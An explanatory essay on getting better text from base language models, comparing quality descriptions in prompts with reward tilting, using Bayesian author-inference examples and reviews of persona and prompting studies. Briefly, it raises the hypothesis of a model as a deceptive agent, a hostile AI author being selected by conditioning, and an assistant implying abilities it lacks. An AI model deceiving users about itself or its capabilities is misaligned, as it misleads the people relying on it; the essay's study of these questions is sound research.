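# Prompting a base model with a description of quality, compared with tilting it by a reward

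## Base models, prompts and rewards

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to predict the next piece of a document from what comes before. A model with only this training is called a base model. It writes text that resembles its training data, with good and bad text in roughly the same proportions. There are two broad ways to get better text from it. One is to put a description of quality in the prompt, such as a heading that announces an expert's answer, so that the likely continuation is whatever usually follows such a heading. The other is to score the model's outputs with a number, called a reward, and make high-scoring outputs more probable. Both methods shift the base model's probabilities, but the resulting probabilities can differ.

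### What a base model learns

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the model treats the probability of a whole text as a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model to make the real documents as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over the text. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of documents with a certain opening continue with one word and 30% with another, the best prediction is 70% and 30%. A model that gave the more common word a probability of 100% would incur an infinite penalty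 the first time the other word appeared.

Matching the frequencies takes a good deal of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires knowing how to multiply. They also show a story written by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and the story ends with David's lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model has to represent what each character wants and knows.

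A base model generates text by repeated prediction. It gives a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. A text produced this way is a sample, and two samples from the same opening can differ greatly. Taking the most probable token at every step doesn't necessarily produce the best text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* with davinci, an early base model from OpenAI, and got a lot of repetition and memorised passages.

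### Why a question gets a typical continuation

On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, another question or a set of exam options. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes several samples from the older GPT-3. One prompt asked what a list in some code was for, and GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options. Another asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time, and GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments. These continuations are quite reasonable if the prompts are taken to be from an exam paper and a sheet of writing exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, likewise said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the words were on a random webpage.

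Larger base models behave the same way. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model (one trained further on instructions, human preferences or rewards), named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the right name, so the difference here is in format.

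Quality is harder to prompt for than format, because a base model can produce text in exactly the right format that is no better than what people usually write. Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and its continuation began by saying that, unfortunately, there is no single solution. They interpret this as a prediction about documents with such headings, which seldom contain a full solution. The example is more an illustration than a test, because the model was tuned (though they report the same impression from the base davinci) and no model of that time could have supplied a real solution under any heading. But the same reasoning applies to questions that a model could answer well. If most people who answer a question get it wrong, the training penalty is lowest for a model that gets it wrong equally often.

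### Prompts as conditions

Conditioning a probability distribution on an event means keeping only the cases where the event holds and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose 1% of web pages are recipes, and the word "preheat" appears on 90% of recipes and 1% of other pages. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the word's presence raises the probability that a page is a recipe from 1% to (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 48%.

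Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting a base model as conditioning on a particular sequence of tokens existing in the world. The model infers backwards from those tokens to the circumstances that probably produced them, and then forwards to what else those circumstances would produce. As an example of the backward step, they note that if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday. Similarly, a reader who sees "preheat" infers a recipe and then expects a list of ingredients.

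Developers can get quite far with prompting alone. Marks and colleagues describe work from 2021 that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. This made helpful replies the probable continuation without changing the model's weights. Researchers still use base models in this way when they want typical human behaviour. To imitate a Reddit user, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used a prompt made up of the thread's title, opening post and later comments, followed by the name of the user who was to write next. The prompt contained no instructions.

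### Simulator and simulacrum

The phrase "the model's answer" is awkward because the same model will write a physician's answer under one prompt and a crank's under another. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a vocabulary for this problem. The simulator is the predicting model, and a simulacrum is a character or process whose behaviour it predicts, such as David in the story above. The simulator is comparable to the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam. If the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student and not to those laws.

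A simulacrum can be an agent with goals and plans, even though the simulator is not. A model that predicts chess games well must predict moves aimed at winning for both White and Black, so it cannot be described as trying to win for either. Training also does not reward the model for scheming to make later text easier to predict, because each guess is scored against a fixed document and the model's own output never enters the data. janus proposed the general thesis that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. Hubinger and colleagues think this is basically right, but they treat "predictor" as one of several hypotheses about what goes on inside a large language model. The others include a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent.

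The simulator need not settle on one character either. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares it to a player in the game of twenty questions who never picks an object but keeps each reply consistent with the earlier ones. Each reply rules out some objects until few remain. On this account, a dialogue model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the text grows. The paper adds that this is not a claim about how the model is built, and that the model need not hold an explicit list of characters.

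### Rewards and tuned models

Tilting a base model by a reward requires a way to give each output a number that reflects its quality. Sometimes a simple check can supply the reward, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. For matters of taste or judgement, developers train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. They train it on human comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In InstructGPT, the difference between two responses' scores represented the log odds that a person would prefer the first to the second.

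KL divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the average value of log(new probability / old probability) over texts drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical distributions are zero nats apart. A model that used to give two answers equally often, and now always gives the first, has moved by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

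Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences and then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model limits how far the language model moves from it. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, which is called reward tilting. A smaller penalty weight (beta) makes the tilt stronger.

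The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses and rank model outputs. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. It then trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The KL penalty measured distance from the fine-tuned model rather than from GPT-3, so the reward tilted a model that imitation had already changed.

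That work also contains an early contest between prompting and reward. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Two of the researchers then spent an hour each looking for the best text to put in front of GPT-3 to get it to follow instructions, and the better prefix, chosen by reward-model score, cut the figure to 71%. A good prompt recovered part of the gap and left most of it. The prefix consisted of examples, though, which is not the same as a description of quality, and the judges came from the group whose preferences had trained the reward model. (A separate group with no part in the training ranked the models in much the same way.)

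Researchers disagree about how much a reward adds to what a base model already contains. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone, since the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. Lambert accepts something like this for light tuning but thinks it fails for the most compute-intensive recent models. RLHF is now one stage among several, and developers also run long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches base models to write out extended chains of reasoning and improves their results on a range of tests. The two views are less opposed than they seem, because a tilt can make a very rare kind of text common. However, describing training as reweighting does little to explain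 how a training run finds such text.

### An example: answers to a health question

An invented example makes the two methods easier to compare. A web page contains a health question, and four kinds of author answer such questions. The figures below are also invented.

| Author | Share of answers | Correct | Contribution to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5% | 90% | 4.5 points |
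| Layperson | 80% | 40% | 32 points |
| Promoter selling something | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| AI system | 5% | 80% | 4 points |
| **All answers** | **100%** | | **43.5%** |

A base model that predicted this page perfectly would reproduce its mixture of authors. Given only the question, it would write a correct answer 43.5% of the time, and more training on the same data would not raise that figure. The range of likely authors would narrow as the sampled answer grew. For example, if the opening sentence contained a discount code, the author would almost certainly be the promoter. Only one sample in twenty would be the specialist's kind of answer.

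There are two ways to raise the 43.5%. One is to describe a good answer in the prompt, so that the model predicts what authors write after such a description. The other is to reward correct answers, which shifts the model's probabilities towards them.

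## What a description of quality tells a base model

Given only the health question, a base model would answer correctly 43.5% of the time. Adding the heading "An expert-written answer" to the prompt gives the model no new medical knowledge, but it changes the model's estimate of who is writing, which changes the answer. Whether the answer improves depends on who uses such headings.

### From the heading to the author

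Let d stand for the description, a for a kind of author and x for a possible continuation. The model's prediction is an average over authors:

p(x | d) = Σₐ p(a | d) · p(x | a, d)

The first factor is the probability that the author is of kind a, given the description. The second is the probability that this author, having written the description, would go on to write x. Bayes' rule supplies the first factor:

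p(a | d) = p(d | a) · p(a) / p(d)

Here p(a) is the share of all answers written by a given kind of author, p(d | a) is how often that kind of author uses the description, and p(d) is how often the description appears overall. The table below applies the formula to the heading, again with invented figures.

| Author | Share of all answers | Share of own answers with the heading | Answers by this author with the heading | Share once the heading is there |
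|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5% | 2% | 0.10% | 7% |
| Layperson | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 6% |
| Promoter | 10% | 10% | 1.00% | 72% |
| AI system | 5% | 4% | 0.20% | 14% |

(The last column adds up to 99% because of rounding.) The most likely author is now a promoter. Weighting each author's rate of correct answers by that author's new share gives an overall rate of 42.2%, so the heading makes a correct answer slightly less likely. The heading nearly rules out laypeople and raises the specialist's share from 5% to 7%, but promoters were already twice as common as specialists and use the heading five times as often.

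A source mark, such as the web address of a medical college, could replace the heading. If it appears on 2% of specialists' answers and 0.01% of everyone else's, an answer with the mark has a 91% probability of being by a specialist and an 85.8% probability of being correct. Specialists use the mark no more often than they used the heading, but it works better because other people hardly ever use it. If it appeared on 0.1% of everyone else's answers, the probability of a correct answer would drop to 66.2%.

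These calculations assume that the description matters only as evidence of who the author is. A specialist who bothers to write the heading may also take more care over the answer, and the second factor in the formula can account for that.

"Author" is also shorthand for a writer and their circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model can't represent a writer in isolation, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent the writer's immediate circumstances in some detail and remote ones more roughly. What the model infers also depends on the information it already has. In their example, a model is given the news that Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew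 up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. Similarly, the effect of a heading depends on the model's own statistics about headings, which may be quite different from what the person writing the prompt assumes.

### Evidence that models infer an author

Language models can learn to make this kind of inference without author labels. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, with the three types equally likely, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O. About two-thirds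 of the articles therefore kept to one coherent set of beliefs, although the articles contradicted one another, as they did in the encyclopedia.

Andreas then found that a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A text 89% of the time. The second result matters more here because it shows that the network's internal estimate of the author controls what it writes next. A description in a prompt would have to work by shifting the same estimate through the input.

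The toy encyclopedia contains little to learn except the author's type, but Andreas also recounts an experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues (2017). They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. However, whether a reviewer likes a product is a much simpler property than expertise.

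Another of Andreas's examples comes closer to a description of quality. A prompt to a tuned version of GPT-3 says that Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. When it says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then adds that this is wrong. The correct physics was available to the model both times, and the description of Pat determined whether Pat got it right. Andreas cautions that the experiments cover narrow aspects of belief and intention, all in English, and that real models infer such things much less cleanly than the toy network does.

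*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) studied judgments about authorship directly by having a model take on various personas and asking, under each one, whether it had written a given text. The researchers compared how uncertain the model was about a text as its usual assistant and as the persona that wrote it. The larger the gap, the less often the assistant said it had written the text, with a correlation of −0.88 across ten personas. The researchers suggest Bayesian inference as an explanation but have not traced a mechanism inside the model.

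*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a way to get such judgments from base models as well. The prompt quotes a text and asks, in German, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The researchers compare the probabilities of the two one-word answers, averaging over both orders of the options to cancel any effect of position. In principle, the same method could measure how much a heading changes a base model's estimate of the author.

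### Observation conditionals and cameras

The expert heading is evidence only that someone wrote it, which is a problem even for a perfect predictor of text. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts a security camera's footage of a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks the same as it would without the theft. The model may represent the theft, but its prediction of the footage won't reveal it.

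For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns facts about the world into training text. People write things and put some of them online, a program collects some of the pages, filters discard part of the collection, and another program splits the rest into tokens. A fact can serve as a condition only if it leaves a trace in the resulting text. Someone can therefore condition the model on a page having the heading "An expert-written answer", but not on an expert having actually written the page, because the camera records only words. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what the camera records an observation conditional.

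In the running example, the answer would be correct 90% of the time if we could condition on the author being a specialist. Conditioning on the heading gives 42.2%. The source mark closes most of this gap, but it is also an observation, and it works only because it is so rarely false.

Hubinger and colleagues' samples from GPT-3.5 show that a detail suggesting a document's source can change what the model writes. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model responded evasively. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same heading, and the model wrote an introduction that announced a full solution and outlined what the report would cover. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe.) They infer that the model assigns a higher probability to a document solving the problem, or at least claiming to, when it has ARC's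 name on it.

We can't tell from the sample which of those two very different possibilities is true. The printed passage contains the claim and an outline but no solution. The model was again the tuned one, and the paper's remarks on the base model davinci mention only the plain heading. Both samples were first attempts rather than the best of many, but a single pair is weak evidence. In this pair, a source's name changed an evasion into an apparent attempt, but we don't know whether that attempt was the best the model could do.

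### Fiction, false dates and prompts

A description can also change the model's estimate of what kind of document it is continuing. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit a serious textbook or an April Fools' Day post equally well. In the formula, parodists are another kind of author, and they use superlatives freely.

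Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, give an example in which the prompt is a story. The narrator uses a machine called the Expert Generator to find the person best qualified to say how humanity should make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, and GPT-3 supplied the name Elon Musk. The narrator then expresses surprise, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The prompt failed as a way of finding an expert, but the name is a fairly reasonable prediction about fiction, since a story is more likely to feature a celebrity than an obscure researcher.

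Future dates cause a similar problem. Someone might date an article to 2050 to get more advanced research. But the training data contains nothing written in 2050, and it does contain present-day writing with future dates, so the article more likely comes from a present-day author imagining the future. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present in such texts. When they asked an earlier tuned model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date.

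But the pattern was irregular. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when it was dated 2100, and it accepted an article about snow in New York dated July. The researchers lean weakly towards the view that the model treats text about the future as fiction. They had planned to show that a future date improved the alignment sample, but dropped the example when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

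If a description is unlikely enough, the best explanation for it may be that someone is prompting a language model. The web contains many prompts and models' replies to them. A model that continues the text on this assumption might only extend the prompt, much as GPT-3 once followed a request for a story with three more story assignments. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this problem for commercial reasons, because a model that only lengthens prompts is of little use.

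### More observations and genuine labels

The simplest way to correct a misreading is to add observations. For the textbook, Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing that it was online on several days other than 1 April, that reliable newspapers reported on it, and that researchers signed cryptographic statements vouching for it. These observations are all much more likely for a real textbook than for an April Fools' joke.

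Two observations can raise correctness more together than separately. Suppose the health prompt also includes the page's list of links, and none of them leads to a shop, which is true of 5% of promoters' answers and 90% of everyone else's. The list alone raises correctness only from 43.5% to 44.9%, because most of the remaining authors are laypeople. The heading alone lowers it to 42.2%. If each kind of author uses the two independently, together they raise it to 68.6%, because the heading removes most of the laypeople and the list removes most of the promoters. The most likely author is now an AI system (46%), ahead of the specialist (23%). This is harmless in this example but would be dangerous if the system were hostile.

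The other remedy is to train the model on documents labeled with their actual date and web address. A prompt could then specify that an article appeared on nytimes.com, which is much stronger evidence than the words "New York Times" in the text. An author can write any heading but can't fake the address, because the people who collect the data record it. Hubinger and colleagues would insert the labels at random points in each document, so the model would also learn to guess the date and address of any text, and a user could ask for those guesses.

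This depends on the developers keeping the training labels accurate, since even a small rate of false labels can do harm, as the 66.2% result above shows. A made-up label in a prompt should do no harm if the model has learned to predict its training data and treats the label as part of that data.

Labels also make it harder for the model to detect that its input is a prompt, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could hide this from a very capable model, because some things, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, are much easier to check than to fake. They put more hope in a model that detects the prompt and still predicts what would follow if the text were real. They consider this plausible but are quite uncertain.

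### Showing quality instead of describing it

A prompt can supply evidence of quality without mentioning quality. Reynolds and McDonell point out that GPT-3's output covers every way that any person might continue the prompt, a much wider range than one person's. A good prompt therefore has to conflict with unwanted continuations. Their example is the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is another French sentence, because nothing in the prompt rules out a longer French passage. A line break or quotation marks around the sentence make this less likely but still leave some room for it. Putting the labels "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it leaves almost none.

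They also wrote a prompt that describes quality, in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". On the larger of two GPT-3 models, this prompt scored 32.9 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, while the prompt with plain labels scored 33.3. On the smaller model, the prompt describing quality scored three points higher than the plain labels. Both prompts did far better on the larger model than OpenAI's format, which scored 18.7 without examples. Much of the gain seems to have come from making the task unmistakable.

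Context can also convey qualities that a list of instructions would undermine. Reynolds and McDonell warn that asking GPT-3 to be thorough, explain simply and point out mistakes may produce a comic dialogue with an increasingly exasperated partner. They recommend setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student instead, where readers already expect those qualities.

Examples are also evidence about the author, and they are harder to fake than a heading. Suppose the health prompt shows five earlier questions, each followed by a correct answer from the same author. A promoter gets five in a row right about once in 400 attempts, while a specialist does so 59% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the author then has a 54% chance of being a specialist and a less than 1% chance of being a promoter. The next answer is correct 79.2% of the time, rising to 87.5% after ten correct examples. However,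 whoever writes the prompt must already have correct answers to the example questions.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out when examples identify a hidden source. In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that governs which words follow which. A prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". To predict "Polish", the model has to infer the concept that the examples share. Their formula is the same as the author formula, but with concepts in place of authors.

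After n examples, a wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is exp(n · r), before accounting for how common each was at the start. Here r is the average logarithm of the ratio of each example's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the health example, each correct answer multiplies the layperson's weight relative to the specialist's by 0.4/0.9, so r is about −0.81.

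A string of examples doesn't read like ordinary text, however, since biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a model still identifies the right concept if the information in each example outweighs the error these jumps introduce, so longer examples help. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the right concept is among those in the training data, though other researchers have since relaxed some of its assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, cites a result by Jeon and colleagues that bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of possible sources and τ is the length of the context. A wider range of sources therefore requires only slightly more text.

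Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents drawn from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. When all the training documents came from one concept, adding examples made no difference. This supports the idea that the networks use the examples to tell concepts apart.

Examples can also mislead the model. Adding one example to Reynolds and McDonell's plain labels cut the larger model's score from 33.3 to 27.6, and ten examples brought it back to 33.4. GPT-3 treated the single example as an earlier part of the same narrative. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in one of their artificial settings and suspect that the unfamiliar layout distracts the model at first.

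### The plausibility ceiling

Even strong evidence about the author can't bring out an answer that the model wouldn't predict from any author. In the simple version of the health example, correctness can't exceed 90%, because that is the specialist's rate. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a model predicting the present will predict only what someone could plausibly produce now. A model might be able to do a task better than any person alive, but a prompt would not reveal this if no plausible author could do it that well.

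This limit applies to the alignment heading. Suppose one document in a billion contains a real solution, and half of those carry the heading. Suppose also that one in 100,000 is by an enthusiast without a solution, and a tenth of those carry it. Then only about one in 2,000 documents with the heading contains a solution, even though people with a real solution use the heading five times as often as the enthusiasts do.

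To raise the ceiling, developers could train a model on documents in order of date, so that it gets used to predicting text from later than anything it has seen, and then ask it about the future. They could also filter out training text that makes an achievement look implausible, although the model might then learn to predict the filter. The model may also infer that the whole field is further along, which would make a solution less surprising.

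Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for more than a model can deliver, because very demanding conditions make strange explanations more likely. They suggest listing conditions from modest to extreme, measuring the results for each, and stopping when the results no longer improve.

### Whether a prompt is really evidence about the world

So far I have treated the prompt as an observation of some document in the world. A prompt such as "You are a very skilled researcher" fits this account badly, because it is an instruction to a reader and skilled researchers rarely begin their papers that way. Such sentences appear mostly in games, motivational writing and prompts for AI systems. Making the model represent the writer as skilled would require something like what Andreas did to the toy network, setting its internal state directly. The prompt only adds tokens, and the model may draw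 some other conclusion from them. Hubinger and colleagues can reply that the sentence is still an observation, just a poor one. I think that reply is right, but it means that an argument about what a skilled and well-meaning researcher would write doesn't automatically apply to the output of a prompt that contains those words.

The formula may also fail for prompts unlike anything in the training data, because it averages over sources the model has learned about. If a prompt describes a researcher far better than any on record, the model has to extrapolate, and its mistakes need not resemble those of any human. Xie and colleagues found that their networks could not use examples from concepts missing from the training data. Those networks were tiny and the new concepts were random, so the result is only weak evidence about large models.

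Their results also show that a low training penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will draw the right conclusion from an unusual prompt. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, though the order seems to carry little information about the source. Two of their networks, one with 12 layers and one with 16, predicted held-out text equally well, but their accuracy on the prompts was 81% and 85%. A network of an older design predicted the text slightly worse than either and reached 96%.

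## Experiments on asking for quality in the prompt

Code is useful for testing how the quality of a prompt affects what a base model writes next, because automatic tests can check every program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), researchers at OpenAI studied Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code from GitHub. The extra training also used only next-token prediction, so Codex counts as a base model here.

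One experiment tested Codex on 158 short programming problems. Before each one, the prompt contained three other problems with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or nothing. The bugs were common ones, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size, presumably because larger models are better at noticing the mistakes. It also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. The author formula accounts for both results, since a programmer who has just made three mistakes will probably make more, and an unknown programmer is worse than one with three correct solutions.

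Some of the prompts also contained a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs. This comment is close to a pure description of quality. It helped only a little, as one would expect, since anyone can type such a comment.

The researchers doubt the alternative explanation that buggy code confused Codex because it was unfamiliar, since GitHub is full of such bugs. But buggy code can confuse models in another way. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four smaller code models the first part of a function and had them finish it. When that part contained a potential bug, the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%, below the 3.9–9.3% that passed with no partial code at all. In 90% of instances, the bug didn't change the models' usual completions, which no longer worked.

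This much larger drop is therefore weak evidence about whether models infer that the code's author is a bad programmer. The Codex result is better evidence because Codex wrote each new function from scratch, so the earlier bugs could affect the result only by changing what it wrote. More recently, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that models completing bug-prone code produced correct and buggy versions about equally often.

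### Showing a base model a good assistant

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a prompt of fourteen sample conversations on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Two of the researchers wrote the 4,600-word prompt without much planning. The assistant in the conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate.

The main test used about 200 pairs of responses, designed to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A model scored a point for each pair in which it favoured the better response. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better with it. Scores for harmlessness also rose, although the assistant in the prompt never has to refuse a harmful request. The models seem to have inferred a general character from the conversations in the prompt and applied it to new situations, as the author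 formula would predict.

The other results were more mixed:

- **Toxicity:** without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the opening text was itself toxic, the reduction was greater in larger models.
- **Truthfulness:** on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models do worse, the gain was slight and limited to the largest models. (The researchers measured this on models they had trained to behave as if the prompt were present.) A prompt made of TruthfulQA's own examples helped much more.
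- **Coding:** in versions trained further on code, the prompt made the small models worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better.

Askell and colleagues doubt that prompting can go much further, because a prompt may only get the model to imitate its training data. The limit they suspect is much like the plausibility ceiling. They also point out that a model imitating an honest assistant may not be honest about itself. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

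Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared prompted base models with tuned versions of the same models. Their prompt, called URIAL, contains three sample exchanges and a general description of a helpful, polite and honest assistant. They gave each model 1,000 requests and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the average scores.

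| Base model | Plain question-and-answer template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (imitation of examples) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Prompting did much better here than in the InstructGPT comparison, where the best prefix closed less than half of the gap. Part of the reason may be that the judges reward style. Lin and colleagues rewrote their sample answers to restate the question, list detailed points and end with a friendly summary, because people tend to prefer answers like that. With ordinary sample answers and no description, the smaller Llama model scored only 3.18. The study doesn't separate the effects of the description and the rewriting, so we can't tell how much the description contributed.

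However, the judges' ratings of factuality also rose, from 3.14 with the plain template to 4.16 with URIAL, close to the tuned model's 4.26. A language model gave these ratings without checking responses against an answer key, though human judges comparing pairs of responses agreed with the model's judgments 87.8% of the time. The prompted models remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say those tasks may still need tuning.

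They also looked at where tuning changes a model's output. They took answers from the tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama and checked what the base model predicted for each token, given the same preceding text. The tuned model's choice was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most differences were in words of style and caution, such as "However" and "Thank". They conclude that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from the base model. I think that's plausible for these requests, but the base model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. On its own, the base model might have begun differently, and a single changed token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

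### Expert personas in tuned models

Most studies of expert descriptions use tuned models. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested nine tuned models on 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions from the large MMLU collection. They tried 162 roles, including lawyer, mother and software engineer. Each prompt told the model that it had the role, told it that it was talking to someone in the role, or contained only the question.

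No role made the models significantly more accurate than the question alone did. Most had no significant effect, and some made the models less accurate. Two of the models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to all 162 roles. Roles from the same field as the question worked slightly better than others. Telling the model it was talking to someone in the role also worked slightly better than telling it that it had the role itself.

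Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but the researchers' methods for predicting that role were often no better than picking at random. This isn't very surprising, because when 162 roles are tried on a multiple-choice question, some of the answers will be right by luck.

Later studies find that the effect depends on the task. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently made performance worse, even in the largest models. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes effects on accuracy as sometimes small, uneven and hard to predict, citing a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School among other studies.

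Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied six tuned models. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model with no persona correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician persona.

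The same personas raised scores in five of eight categories on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests whose answers a language model grades out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues think personas help with things that tuning teaches, such as format and tone, and interfere with recalling facts. The results fit this explanation only loosely, because scores rose for reasoning but fell for mathematics.

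They also found that in models trained to imitate another model's long chains of reasoning, almost any persona improved answers to reasoning, coding and science questions. An expert persona had little or no advantage over a random one, so the gain may have come from the longer prompt.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared a bare question with three kinds of expert prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions. The expert prompts did best on requests for advice and in medicine and psychology. The bare question did better on requests for explanations in finance, law, science and technology, where short, plain answers were preferable. An expert persona thus makes a model write like someone giving a consultation, which only sometimes suits the reader's needs.

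### Why these results may not apply to base models

A tuned model already writes as a competent assistant, so adding a description of competence to the prompt changes little. Suppose that, in the health example, tuning has removed the laypeople and promoters and left specialists and AI systems in equal shares. The tuned model then answers correctly 85% of the time with no description. The web address of a medical college, which raised the base model's accuracy from 43.5% to 85.8%, raises the tuned model's only to about 90%. The expert heading lowers it slightly, to 83.3%, because AI systems use the heading more often than specialists do. Both effects are small enough that an experimenter could easily miss them.

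Exam questions make this problem worse, because the likely continuation of a four-option exam question is its official answer, no matter who is supposed to be answering. Personas should matter more for questions that people usually get wrong in writing.

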